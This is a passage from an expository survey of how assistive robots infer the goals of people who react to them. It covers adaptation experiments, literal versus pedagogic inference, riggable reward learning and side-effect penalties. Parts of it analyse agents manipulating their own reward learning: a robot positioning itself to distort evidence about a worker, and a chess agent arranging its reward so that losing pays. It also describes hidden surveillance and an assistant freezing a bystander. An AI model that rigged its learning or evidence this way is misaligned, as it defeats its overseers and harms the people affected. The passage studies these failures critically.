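In the main experiment, 69 people worked online with a video of the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues told them the table was already turned slightly towards the arrangement the robot did not prefer, to make that arrangement look closer. They excluded anyone who chose the robot's arrangement anyway. One robot used the adaptation model, one always insisted on its own arrangement, and one learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them in training. With the adaptation model, 57% of people ended up using the robot's arrangement, compared with 26% after training with swapped roles (p = 0.036). People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048), but were no more satisfied with it.

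The experiment shows that a robot can use a reaction model to get more people to change course without losing their trust. But the participants had little at stake. They preferred their arrangement because it looked slightly closer, and giving it up took a few clicks. The experiment doesn't show how people behave when they have more at stake, such as a worker who needs the axe and so has a better reason to refuse to change course.

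A pilot study with 30 people shows how a poor reaction model can mislead the robot. The model assumed that people remembered only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot gave way to each other at the same moment, and the person then went back to her original choice. She was insisting on her own arrangement, but because the robot had just switched to it, she appeared under the model to be following the robot. The robot therefore inferred that she was adaptable and insisted on its own arrangement. Extending the modelled memory to three steps corrected the inference from the same behaviour.

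Adaptability also depended on what people had learned about the robot. In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where the two had to choose opposite sides. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. They had seen the robot give in, and one explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Those who had adapted to the robot in the table task split evenly between insisting and adapting in the hallway. Behaviour in the first task predicted behaviour in the second only weakly, so $\eta$ is not a stable trait that the robot can measure just once. A person may insist because she expects the robot to yield, like a pedestrian who has learned that automated cars stop. A robot that attributes her insistence only to a preference for her side of the hallway will overestimate that preference.

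When 43 people repeated the table task, those who trusted the robot more at the start were more likely to adapt to it. Those who had insisted on their own way trusted the robot more after it gave in to them, but only 13% of them switched to its arrangement the next time. They had also become more confident that they could complete the task, probably because their own way had worked.

The model leaves out the hardest part of the workshop problem, because the robot can always see which mode a person is in. A single turn of the table shows which arrangement she is trying to reach, so the robot only has to infer how firmly she will stick to it. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that different modes can call for the same action, which then doesn't reveal the mode. They suggest treating the mode as another hidden variable but leave this to future work. In the workshop, people with either goal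 sometimes go to either end, so the goal is always hidden.

### Adapting only to what they have seen

People also adapt partially, without adopting the robot's whole plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues) models people who learn what a robot can do by watching what happens when it acts. A person starts with a mistaken idea of the payoffs. When the robot takes an action, she learns the payoffs for that action with some probability, and if she does, she responds to it as well as possible from then on. She learns nothing about the robot's other actions.

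Sixty people cleared a table with a robot over three rounds, scoring a point for every object in a bin. The robot could reach for the nearest bottle, but would knock a bin off the table unless the person moved it. It could also reach for both bottles, but would fail to lift the far one unless the person had emptied it. Reaching for both scored 0 if the person neither moved the bin nor emptied the bottle, and 4 if she did both. Reaching for only the nearest scored 1, or 3 if she had moved the bin.

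A robot that expected people to learn everything from one demonstration began with the nearest bottle, then reached for both. In one group of ten, six people had moved no closer to emptying the far bottle because they had never seen the robot fail to lift it. A robot with the partial model reached for both bottles in the first round and deliberately failed, to show people the problem. Its teams scored 42% more over the three rounds when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them and told the robot. Even this model overestimated learning at first. It put the probability that people would learn at 0.9, but 73% had learned by the second round.

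A single number for how strongly a bystander reacts to the robot may therefore be too crude. A worker who has seen the robot drop a hammer may keep away when it carries tools but pass close by when its gripper is empty. The robot would need to model what she has seen as well as its own position. People can also change their behavior as they learn about the robot without changing their goals, as the participants did. A naive robot that saw someone suddenly start emptying bottles could conclude that she wanted them empty.

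### Whose goal the robot pursues

Both robots used their models to change what people did. In the table task, the designers based the reward on how well each arrangement suited the job. The person's preference mattered only because the table would not move while she disagreed. This may be acceptable when two partners share a job and one of them knows more about it. But a bystander has her own job, and the robot has no better claim than she does to know which tool she should use.

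The approach is also hardest on obliging people. The robot insists for longer with someone it considers adaptable, so people who readily give way end up doing so more often. In a hallway, an obliging person would lose their preferred side every time, while a stubborn person would keep it. A robot that deliberately fails raises a similar problem because, unlike the volunteers at the table, a worker whose mug it knocks over has not agreed to work with it.

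A considerate agent can also use the same estimate of adaptability to judge how much it can infer from a person's compliance. Suppose a person who prefers the robot's arrangement always goes along with it, and a person who prefers the other goes along with probability $\eta$, her adaptability. If the two preferences start out equally likely, seeing her go along raises the probability that she prefers the robot's arrangement to $1/(1+\eta)$, which is 0.80 for an adaptability of 0.25 but only 0.57 for 0.75. The robot should therefore infer less from the agreement of people who usually go along, and keep their other options open for longer.

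### People who act in order to be understood

People may also change their behaviour to help the robot understand them, as when someone walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Milli and Dragan distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues her objective, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that will teach the robot what the objective is. In their simplest version, the probability that a literal person with reward function $r$ gives a demonstration $d$ is

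$$P_{\text{lit}}(d \mid r) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(r(d)\bigr)$$

A literal robot assumes this model and uses Bayes' rule to get $R_{\text{lit}}(r \mid d)$, its belief about the reward. A pedagogic person prefers demonstrations that would give this robot the right belief:

$$P_{\text{ped}}(d \mid r) \;\propto\; R_{\text{lit}}(r \mid d)$$

A pedagogic robot, finally, assumes that the person is pedagogic.

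If a designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, which kind of robot is safer? Milli and Dragan prove an answer for every game in which the person and robot share a payoff $U$, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. Writing $H$ for the person and $R$ for the robot,

$$U(H_{\text{ped}},R_{\text{ped}}) \ge U(H_{\text{ped}},R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{ped}})$$

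The proof takes one step for each inequality. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't raise the payoff. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because she chooses her behaviour to teach that robot. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't raise the payoff either. A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching.

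They tested this on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, people only had to score points. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn the learner's points as a bonus.

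As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. This is the opposite of what the first inequality predicts, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that people taught inconsistently. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people asked to teach, whereas the literal model fitted almost 90% of the others. In simulations with the same 70% share, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in those simulations, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

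### Why better prediction may not help

Milli and Dragan tried the obvious fix, a more accurate model of people. Their model, a mix of literal and pedagogic behaviour, predicted people better but did not improve the robot's guesses.

They use a small invented data set to show how this can happen. In workshop terms, a worker who wants the axe goes to the axe end twice and waits by the door once. A worker who wants the hammer waits twice and goes to the hammer end four times. One model assumes that both wait a third of the time, which matches the data exactly. The other assumes that the hammer-seeker waits two thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable. But it treats waiting as no evidence at all, so it gives the true goals in the three waiting cases a combined probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. The inaccurate model takes waiting as a sign of the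 hammer and gets $\tfrac13 \times (\tfrac23)^2 \approx 0.148$. (The published proof prints a cube in place of the square, but the conclusion stands.)

The example depends on the robot's starting belief. The robot gives the two goals equal probability, although two thirds of the cases involve the hammer, and the inaccurate model happens to compensate for this error. If the robot starts with a probability of two thirds for the hammer, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. A robot can lose the benefit of a better reaction model if its other assumptions are wrong. Testing how well the model predicts movements won't reveal this problem, so designers need some cases in which they know what people wanted.

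### Does the literal robot stay safer with bystanders?

The middle step of the proof doesn't apply to a bystander, because it assumes that she shares the robot's payoff. When she changes her behaviour in response to the robot, she improves her own outcome, possibly at the robot's expense. Suppose the worker dislikes company and has noticed that the robot comes over to whichever tool she seems to want. She can set off for the hammer, let the robot follow, and then collect the axe alone.

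Suppose a literal worker starts towards the tool she wants 80% of the time, and a worker who uses decoys starts towards the other tool 90% of the time. A robot that takes the second worker's decoys literally is right 10% of the time. A robot that wrongly expects decoys from the literal worker is right 20% of the time. The robot that expects decoys is now the safer choice.

A considerate agent gives some weight to the worker's welfare, so their payoffs partly overlap. The middle step still holds if her gain, multiplied by that weight, is at least as large as the loss her new behaviour causes the agent. It can fail when the agent gives her welfare little weight or when the misunderstanding causes the agent a large loss.

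Most bystanders are probably avoiding the robot or getting on with their work, not teaching or deceiving it. With them, the robot can err by assuming a reaction that isn't there or by missing one that is. In the workshop, missing a reaction is worse. When a naive robot watches an axe-seeker who avoids it, its belief shifts towards the wrong goal by 0.28 in log-odds per move. When a robot expects everyone to halve their visits but meets a worker who ignores it, its belief still shifts towards the right goal, by 1.03 per move if she wants the axe and 0.05 if she wants the hammer.

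The last margin is thin: if the hammer-seeker went to the axe end on more than about 23% of her moves, instead of 20%, the robot would drift towards inferring that she wanted the axe. But that mistake only leads it to hang up an axe nobody needs, whereas the naive robot's mistake leaves someone without a tool she needs. Milli and Dragan's result is a good reason not to assume that people are teaching, but it doesn't justify assuming that the robot has no effect on them.

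### The case for reading people as signalling

Taking people literally also has a drawback that doesn't show up in average accuracy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are in place, and each partner will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

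Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability for the shape with both blocks at the side. A person who wants that shape has to place her block at the side, and a literal person who wants the other does so half the time. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief therefore rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts her block on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which makes the same wrong shape, so she can't get the shape she wants whatever she does. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because placing a block at the side is perfectly rational for both goals.

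A pedagogic robot, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call pragmatic, reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have put her block on top to make this clear, so it takes a block at the side as a signal that she wants the other shape. The table shows the chance of ending up with the right shape when $b = 0.2$.

| Person and robot | Wants both at the side | Wants one on top | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
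| Literal person, literal robot | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal person, pedagogic robot | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person, literal robot | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, with the pedagogic robot doing worst when the person isn't signalling. But the literal robot makes all its mistakes with people who have the less common goal, and they can't correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this matters more than sensitivity to a wrong model, because a pedagogic robot leaves people in control of the outcome.

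That argument is strongest for users who know how the robot reads them. The paper proves that one round of such reasoning is enough to identify the goal, but only if every goal has a distinct signal and signalling takes the person no time or effort. It tests the method on calculated behaviour, not on people. A bystander may have no such signal, since walking to the other end of the workshop to signal her goal takes time. She may also not know that the robot is looking for a signal, which would make her the literal person in the second row.

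### Learning over many rounds

Repeated encounters might let the two sides work out what each other's actions mean. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for a repeated game of this kind in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the person has a private preference and acts, the assistant responds to what it sees, and both receive the same reward. With their methods, the average reward eventually reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption about computational complexity is false.

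A considerate robot among bystanders meets few of the conditions for Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee. The person in their game follows a learning method designed to coordinate with the assistant. The assistant sees the shared reward after every round, but the workshop robot never sees what the worker loses. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to earlier play, and the paper proves that learning is fundamentally limited without this restriction. So the guarantee wouldn't cover a worker who takes on a hammering job because the robot keeps bringing her the hammer.

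People may also be finding out what they want while the robot watches, like someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone. The answer depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that her average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which choice is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last one. It can't reliably learn how much better that choice is, because someone who settles on thrillers behaves the same way whether she strongly prefers them or only slightly.

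A considerate agent needs to know the difference, because it has to weigh what she would lose without the axe against the trouble of hanging it up.

An observer can learn more if the person is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates and those estimates approach the truth fast enough. Her choices then also reveal how strong her preferences are, because she chooses a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the values of her options, up to a fixed normalisation, from how often she has chosen each. Her early mistakes matter less over time because they make up a shrinking share of the record.

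In their setting, though, the observer doesn't affect the person. With a robot at the axe end, the axe-seeker's share of moves to that end falls from 80% to 40%, so the same method would infer a preference for the hammer of $\ln 1.5/\beta$ instead of a preference for the axe of $\ln 4/\beta$. By the same reasoning, the method could still work if the person's reaction faded quickly, but not if it lasted.

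### What a robot cannot learn from one position

When a reaction lasts, two explanations can again fit the same record equally well, and inferring goal and reactivity together does not solve this problem. If the robot always stands at the axe end, an axe-seeker who cuts her visits there to a quarter because of the robot behaves identically to a hammer-seeker who ignores it. Both go to the axe end on 20% of their moves, as the two 0.2 entries in the table at the start of this section show.

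Longer observation rules out the other four combinations but leaves the odds between these two where the robot's starting assumptions put them. Suppose the robot initially considers a hammer-seeker who ignores it six times as likely as an axe-seeker who avoids it this strongly. As it keeps watching, the probability it assigns to the axe will approach 1/7, or about 0.14. That is just below 0.15, so the robot keeps the axe. If the ratio were five to one, it would hang the axe up. Even if the robot has watched her make a thousand moves, its decision depends on a guess about how people react to robots.

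The ambiguity arises because the robot observes one number and has to explain it with two. Let $p$ be how often a worker goes to the axe end when alone. With the robot at the axe end, she goes there with probability

$$p_1 = \rho\, p$$

and many pairs of $\rho$ and $p$ give the same result. If the robot moves to the hammer end, her reaction reduces her visits to that end instead, so she goes to the axe end with probability

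$$p_2 = 1 - \rho\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\rho = 1 + p_1 - p_2, \qquad p = \frac{p_1}{\rho}$$

The robot can therefore learn both her reactivity and her baseline behaviour by observing her from both positions. The axe-seeker who avoids the robot now goes to the axe end on 95% of her moves, and the hammer-seeker who ignores it still goes there on 20%, so each move to the axe end multiplies the odds on the axe by 4.75. Two such moves raise the robot's belief that she wants the axe from 1/7 to 0.79. The robot could change position just to get this evidence, or it could get it while on an errand at the other end.

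This solution assumes that she reacts the same way at both ends. But the hammer-seeker might ignore the robot at the axe end, where there is plenty of room, and cut her visits to the hammer end to a sixteenth when the robot stands in the narrow space there. She would then go to the axe end on 20% of her moves when the robot is at that end and 95% when it is by the hammer, exactly like the axe-seeker. If her reaction can differ freely from place to place, every new position of the robot adds an unknown along with the new observation. Observing how each woman moves when the robot isn't there would distinguish them.

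## Using evidence the agent has not influenced

A robot that knows how the worker moves in its absence doesn't have to guess how she reacts to it. It could learn this from what she did before it arrived, or by going away for a while and leaving a camera running. Designers can also make the robot rely less on its belief about her goal, so that a wrong belief does less harm.

### What people leave behind

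If a vase has stood unbroken for months in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a method of inference. Their robot sees only the state of the room when it starts work, $s_0$, after a person called Alice has been using the room. It looks for the preferences that make this state most likely:

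$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes how much Alice likes or dislikes features such as broken vases, and $\tau$ is a possible sequence of her past actions. The robot didn't see those actions, so it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that could have led to $s_0$, assuming that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. If she didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have broken one by now. The robot can learn little from the room about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

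Suppose the robot arrives at the workshop and finds yesterday's tracks in the sawdust, seven to the axe end and three to the hammer end. The worker made them without a robot in the room, so even a naive robot uses the right likelihood for them. The tracks give odds of $4^7 \times (1/4)^3 = 256$ to 1 that she wanted the axe.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the robot added Alice's inferred preferences to the reward for its own errand. In one world, a battery was missing and a toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put in the last battery when the train needed it. Under two other methods, which penalise changes to the room, the robot let the train stop because using the battery counted as a side effect.

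The method failed when a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, so it avoided it. The same failure could harm a bystander, such as a worker who has never needed the fire exit and so has left no tracks to it. The robot may see no harm in blocking that exit.

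The robot also had to know how its world worked and which features might matter, a requirement that Shah and colleagues call unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this knowledge with learned models. In a physics simulator, the method could reproduce a particular skill from a single state, but that state came from someone performing the skill optimally. A workshop contains traces of several people doing different jobs, none of them perfectly. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the preferences that people share, such as keeping vases intact, from each person's current task. The shared preferences should be easier to infer because everyone's traces are evidence of them.

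### Taking the robot away

The robot can't learn how the worker reacts to it from evidence that predates its arrival. It could measure her reaction by staying away for some periods and comparing her behaviour when it is present and absent. If she goes to the axe end on 80% of her moves when the robot is absent and 40% when it is present, its presence halves how often she goes there. Knowing this, the robot can also use the moves she makes in its presence as evidence.

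The comparison can mislead if the robot's absences coincide with something else that affects the worker's moves. Suppose she ignores the robot but does most of her chopping in the afternoon, so she goes to the axe end on 40% of her moves in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. A robot that works only in the morning would wrongly conclude that its presence halves her visits. It can avoid this by tossing a coin before each period to decide whether to be there. On average, its presence is then unrelated to the time of day or anything else that affects her moves.

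A large reaction can be detected with few observations. With ten independent moves in each condition, the difference between 80% and 40% is two standard errors. If the robot's presence affected her only as much as observation affected people in the Hawthorne studies, lowering her visits from 80% to 77%, detecting the difference equally clearly would take about 1,300 moves in each condition. But a reaction that small would hardly affect the robot's inference in the workshop, so the robot could usually do without the measurement.

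Her reaction may also outlast the robot's visit. If she stays wary for an hour after it leaves and goes to the axe end on only 60% of her moves, the robot will estimate that its presence cuts her visits there by a third instead of a half. Longer absences reduce this error, but they keep the robot from its own job. The robot also learns little from them if it has taken the axe with it.

### Old evidence and new goals

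The tracks in the sawdust show what the worker wanted yesterday. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that she switches to a job that needs the other tool. Even if the robot was certain that she wanted the axe, after ten days without new evidence it should put the probability that she still wants it at only 0.67.

Allowing for such changes can also free a robot from a self-confirming belief. The earlier robot with the correct reaction model kept the axe because it put the probability that she wanted it at 0.12, and then it learned nothing more. If it had allowed for a 5% chance of a change, that probability would rise to 0.158 after one day, just above the threshold of 0.15, and the robot would hang the axe up again. This wouldn't help the naive robot, which divides the odds on the axe by four every time she goes to the hammer end.

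The robot's arrival can change what she wants. If it starts chopping wood, she may take on a job that needs the hammer, and her old tracks will then point to the wrong tool. It isn't obvious whether the robot should serve her old goal or the new one, especially if it caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how hard it is to choose what an AI system should optimise when it can influence people's preferences, and describes the question as still under debate.

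### Watching people secretly

A camera keeps recording when the robot leaves, but the worker may act differently if she knows about it. Hiding the camera would avoid that reaction, but it would also mean recording someone who never agreed to deal with the robot and who can't object because she doesn't know about the camera. She may well mind being recorded, and a considerate agent is supposed to count effects on her welfare.

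In the workshop, hiding the camera would also gain the robot very little. An axe-seeker who doesn't know about the camera shifts the robot's log-odds by 0.83 per move. If she knows about it and reacts about as much as people in the Hawthorne studies, she shifts them by 0.74. A robot with an announced camera would need about an eighth more moves to gather the same evidence. A hidden camera would help more where people with different goals behave almost alike, but the objection to secret recording would be just as strong there.

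### When the agent gains from what it learns

So far the robot has distorted the evidence by accident, but a robot that plans ahead could have a reason to distort it deliberately. If it comes to believe that the worker wants the hammer, it can keep the axe without expecting to harm her. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn which reward function to pursue while already acting to maximise it.

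In their example, a child choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. The child gets a reward of 10 if the chosen career is banking and 1 if it is medicine. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the world that determine the right reward function. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ for each reward function $R$ in each possible world $\mu$ such that, after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations,

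$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it expects to learn on average, and unriggable otherwise. The child's learning process can be of either kind.

| What the child believes about the parents | What asking does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | Either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
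| Each says banker or doctor with equal probability, independently | Either parent gives each career half the time, but the choice of parent matters when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent | Riggable |

In the middle case, suppose that in one world the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banker is the right career, so a fixed rule would have to make banker right in every world where she gives that answer, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, the rule would have to make doctor right in this world too. No fixed rule can do both, so the process is influenceable.

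An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays and which side's victory it is rewarded for. Normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the arrangement, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

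Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history, so the two lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the middle case of the table, with $R_B$ and $R_D$ as the banker and doctor rewards, the new process assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world where both parents say banker, and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ to a world where they disagree. If the mother says banker, these two worlds are equally likely, and their rewards average to exactly $R_B$. The theorem doesn't make the original process more sensible, since the chess agent would still swap its reward.

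An agent with a riggable process may even accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. In the last row of the table, the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the reward of 1 for following the father's advice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses something that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent does make such a choice.

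### Steering and accidental distortion

The naive robot's learning process is riggable. Suppose it starts from even odds and will update its belief after seeing one move. If it is away, the worker is equally likely to go to either end, and its expected belief that she wants the axe stays at 0.50. If it stands at the axe end, she goes there with probability 0.25, so its expected belief is

$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

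With the correct reaction model, the robot's belief after a move to the hammer end is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and its expected belief is 0.50 wherever it stands. If her goal is fixed, this process is also uninfluenceable, because the robot is only finding out a fact about her.

A robot may stand at the axe end because its work is there. The error is then an accident, and the robot would distort the evidence in the other direction if it worked at the hammer end. But suppose a robot can predict how she will react, while its learning rule still ignores the reaction. It plans to keep the axe, and its penalty is ten times the probability it finally assigns to her wanting the axe. Standing at the axe end lowers its expected penalty from 5 to 3.5, while her expected loss stays at 5. The robot therefore has a reason to stand there even if it has no work to do. A robot that predicts people better will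 also be better at finding ways to lower its penalty like this.

### Learning what would have happened without the agent

To remove this incentive, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own message. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise what someone would have written had they never turned it on. This counterfactual method makes any learning process impossible for the agent to influence. The workshop robot would aim at what the worker would have wanted if nobody had switched the robot on.

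They compared the method with ordinary learning in a grid version of the career example. The agent could walk to the money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step usually reduced the reward by 0.1. The father was one square away and the mother two. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated her answer as correct. The table gives each agent's average reward by that standard.

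| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, banker or doctor | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

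The second row is the closest to the workshop. The agent knew that either parent would say doctor, but until it asked, its learning rule gave each career a probability of one half, so it expected 4.9 from taking the money. Likewise, a robot could avoid watching the worker when it expects to learn that she needs the axe.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because both agents are judged against that agent's own target. The counterfactual agent also knew the probabilities of the parents' answers, whereas the workshop robot would have to estimate what the worker would have done in its absence. Without a reaction model, the robot would get this wrong. The counterfactual method removes the incentive to distort the evidence, but the robot still needs old records, periods of absence or a reaction model to avoid distorting it by accident.

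Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can change a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, which is difficult when the robot will meet people they know nothing about.

### Protecting options without settling on a goal

A robot could instead try to protect people regardless of what they want, as with the worst-case reward of Alamdari and colleagues, but this can take more effort than it is worth. If the probability that the worker wants the axe is 0.01, the robot loses 1.5 by hanging it up and prevents an expected loss of only 0.1. With twenty tools that somebody might want, the robot could spend much of its day putting them back.

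The worst-case reward can also fail to protect her. Suppose the workshop's kiln is broken, and anyone who needs it loses 20 whatever the robot does. An axe-seeker without an axe loses only 10, so keeping the axe doesn't change the worst case, and the robot has no reason to hang it up. Measuring how much worse off the robot makes each person would fix this example. But the robot would still have to compare losses between people, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

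In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. Each possible task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all are equally likely. A task that would take $n$ steps is worth $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so the agent loses reward if it makes the task slower or impossible.

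In its basic form, this reward can make an agent harm a bystander. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. The agent took the dish off the belt, because it couldn't do any tasks involving the dish once the person had eaten it. To prevent this, they compared the agent's position with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In a world without chance events, each task is then worth

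$$\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$$

where $n'$ is the number of steps the task would take after doing nothing. The agent no longer gained by saving the dish, and left it alone.

With this change, the agent avoided side effects in all the worlds small enough for exact calculation. An approximate version for larger worlds still caused between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 1 to 3 for an agent without the extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues gave future tasks the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full reward on the current task, or at least 90% of it in the approximate version. The agent lost little reward on the current task only because they set the weight this way.

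Attainable utility preservation instead penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other objectives. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the reward

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $Q_i$ is the value of an action for the $i$-th other objective and $\varnothing$ is again inaction. The absolute value means that the agent pays for improvements as well as losses. They tested it in SafeLife, a game in which an agent builds or removes patterns of cells and should leave green ones alone.

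The penalty used only one other objective, which came from a neural network and not from human preferences, but it still cut side effects to between 28% and about 75% of those of a similar agent without the penalty. The agent also earned 11% more reward on one task, but less on another. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving, which wouldn't help a bystander whose way it was blocking.

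Later work has changed how agents balance caution against their tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight $\lambda$ with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) first rules out actions that exceed a limit on harm to others, then lets the agent choose among the rest according to its own objective. The second change matters more to a bystander, because her protection no longer depends on how much it would set back the robot's task.

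### When the bystander has different abilities

Both the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation measure what the agent itself could do. If a robot with a long arm hangs the axe three metres up, the worker can't reach it, but the robot can still fetch it in two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the task of fetching the axe is worth 0.81 to the robot before and after, so the robot loses no reward. A robot that can't climb stairs also has no reason to keep them clear.

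Alamdari and colleagues avoid this error by using value functions that can belong to other people. The robot then doesn't have to infer a person's goal, but it still needs a correct idea of what that person can do. If it assumes that everyone can step off a kerb, it may treat blocking a ramp as harmless, even when a wheelchair user needs the ramp.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that protects one person's options may reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander walked to goals that kept changing, and boxes could block their way. The assistant tried either to help the user reach a goal it had inferred or to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Neither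 aim took the bystander into account.

They counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 generated layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
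| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them never helped the user. In the last row, the assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment version already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to do this.

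A random assistant can also get in people's way, so these percentages don't measure how much worse off the bystander was than with no assistant. The simulated bystander found its path by a fixed method and didn't learn to avoid the assistant. Yang and colleagues leave the study of bystanders who adapt for future work.

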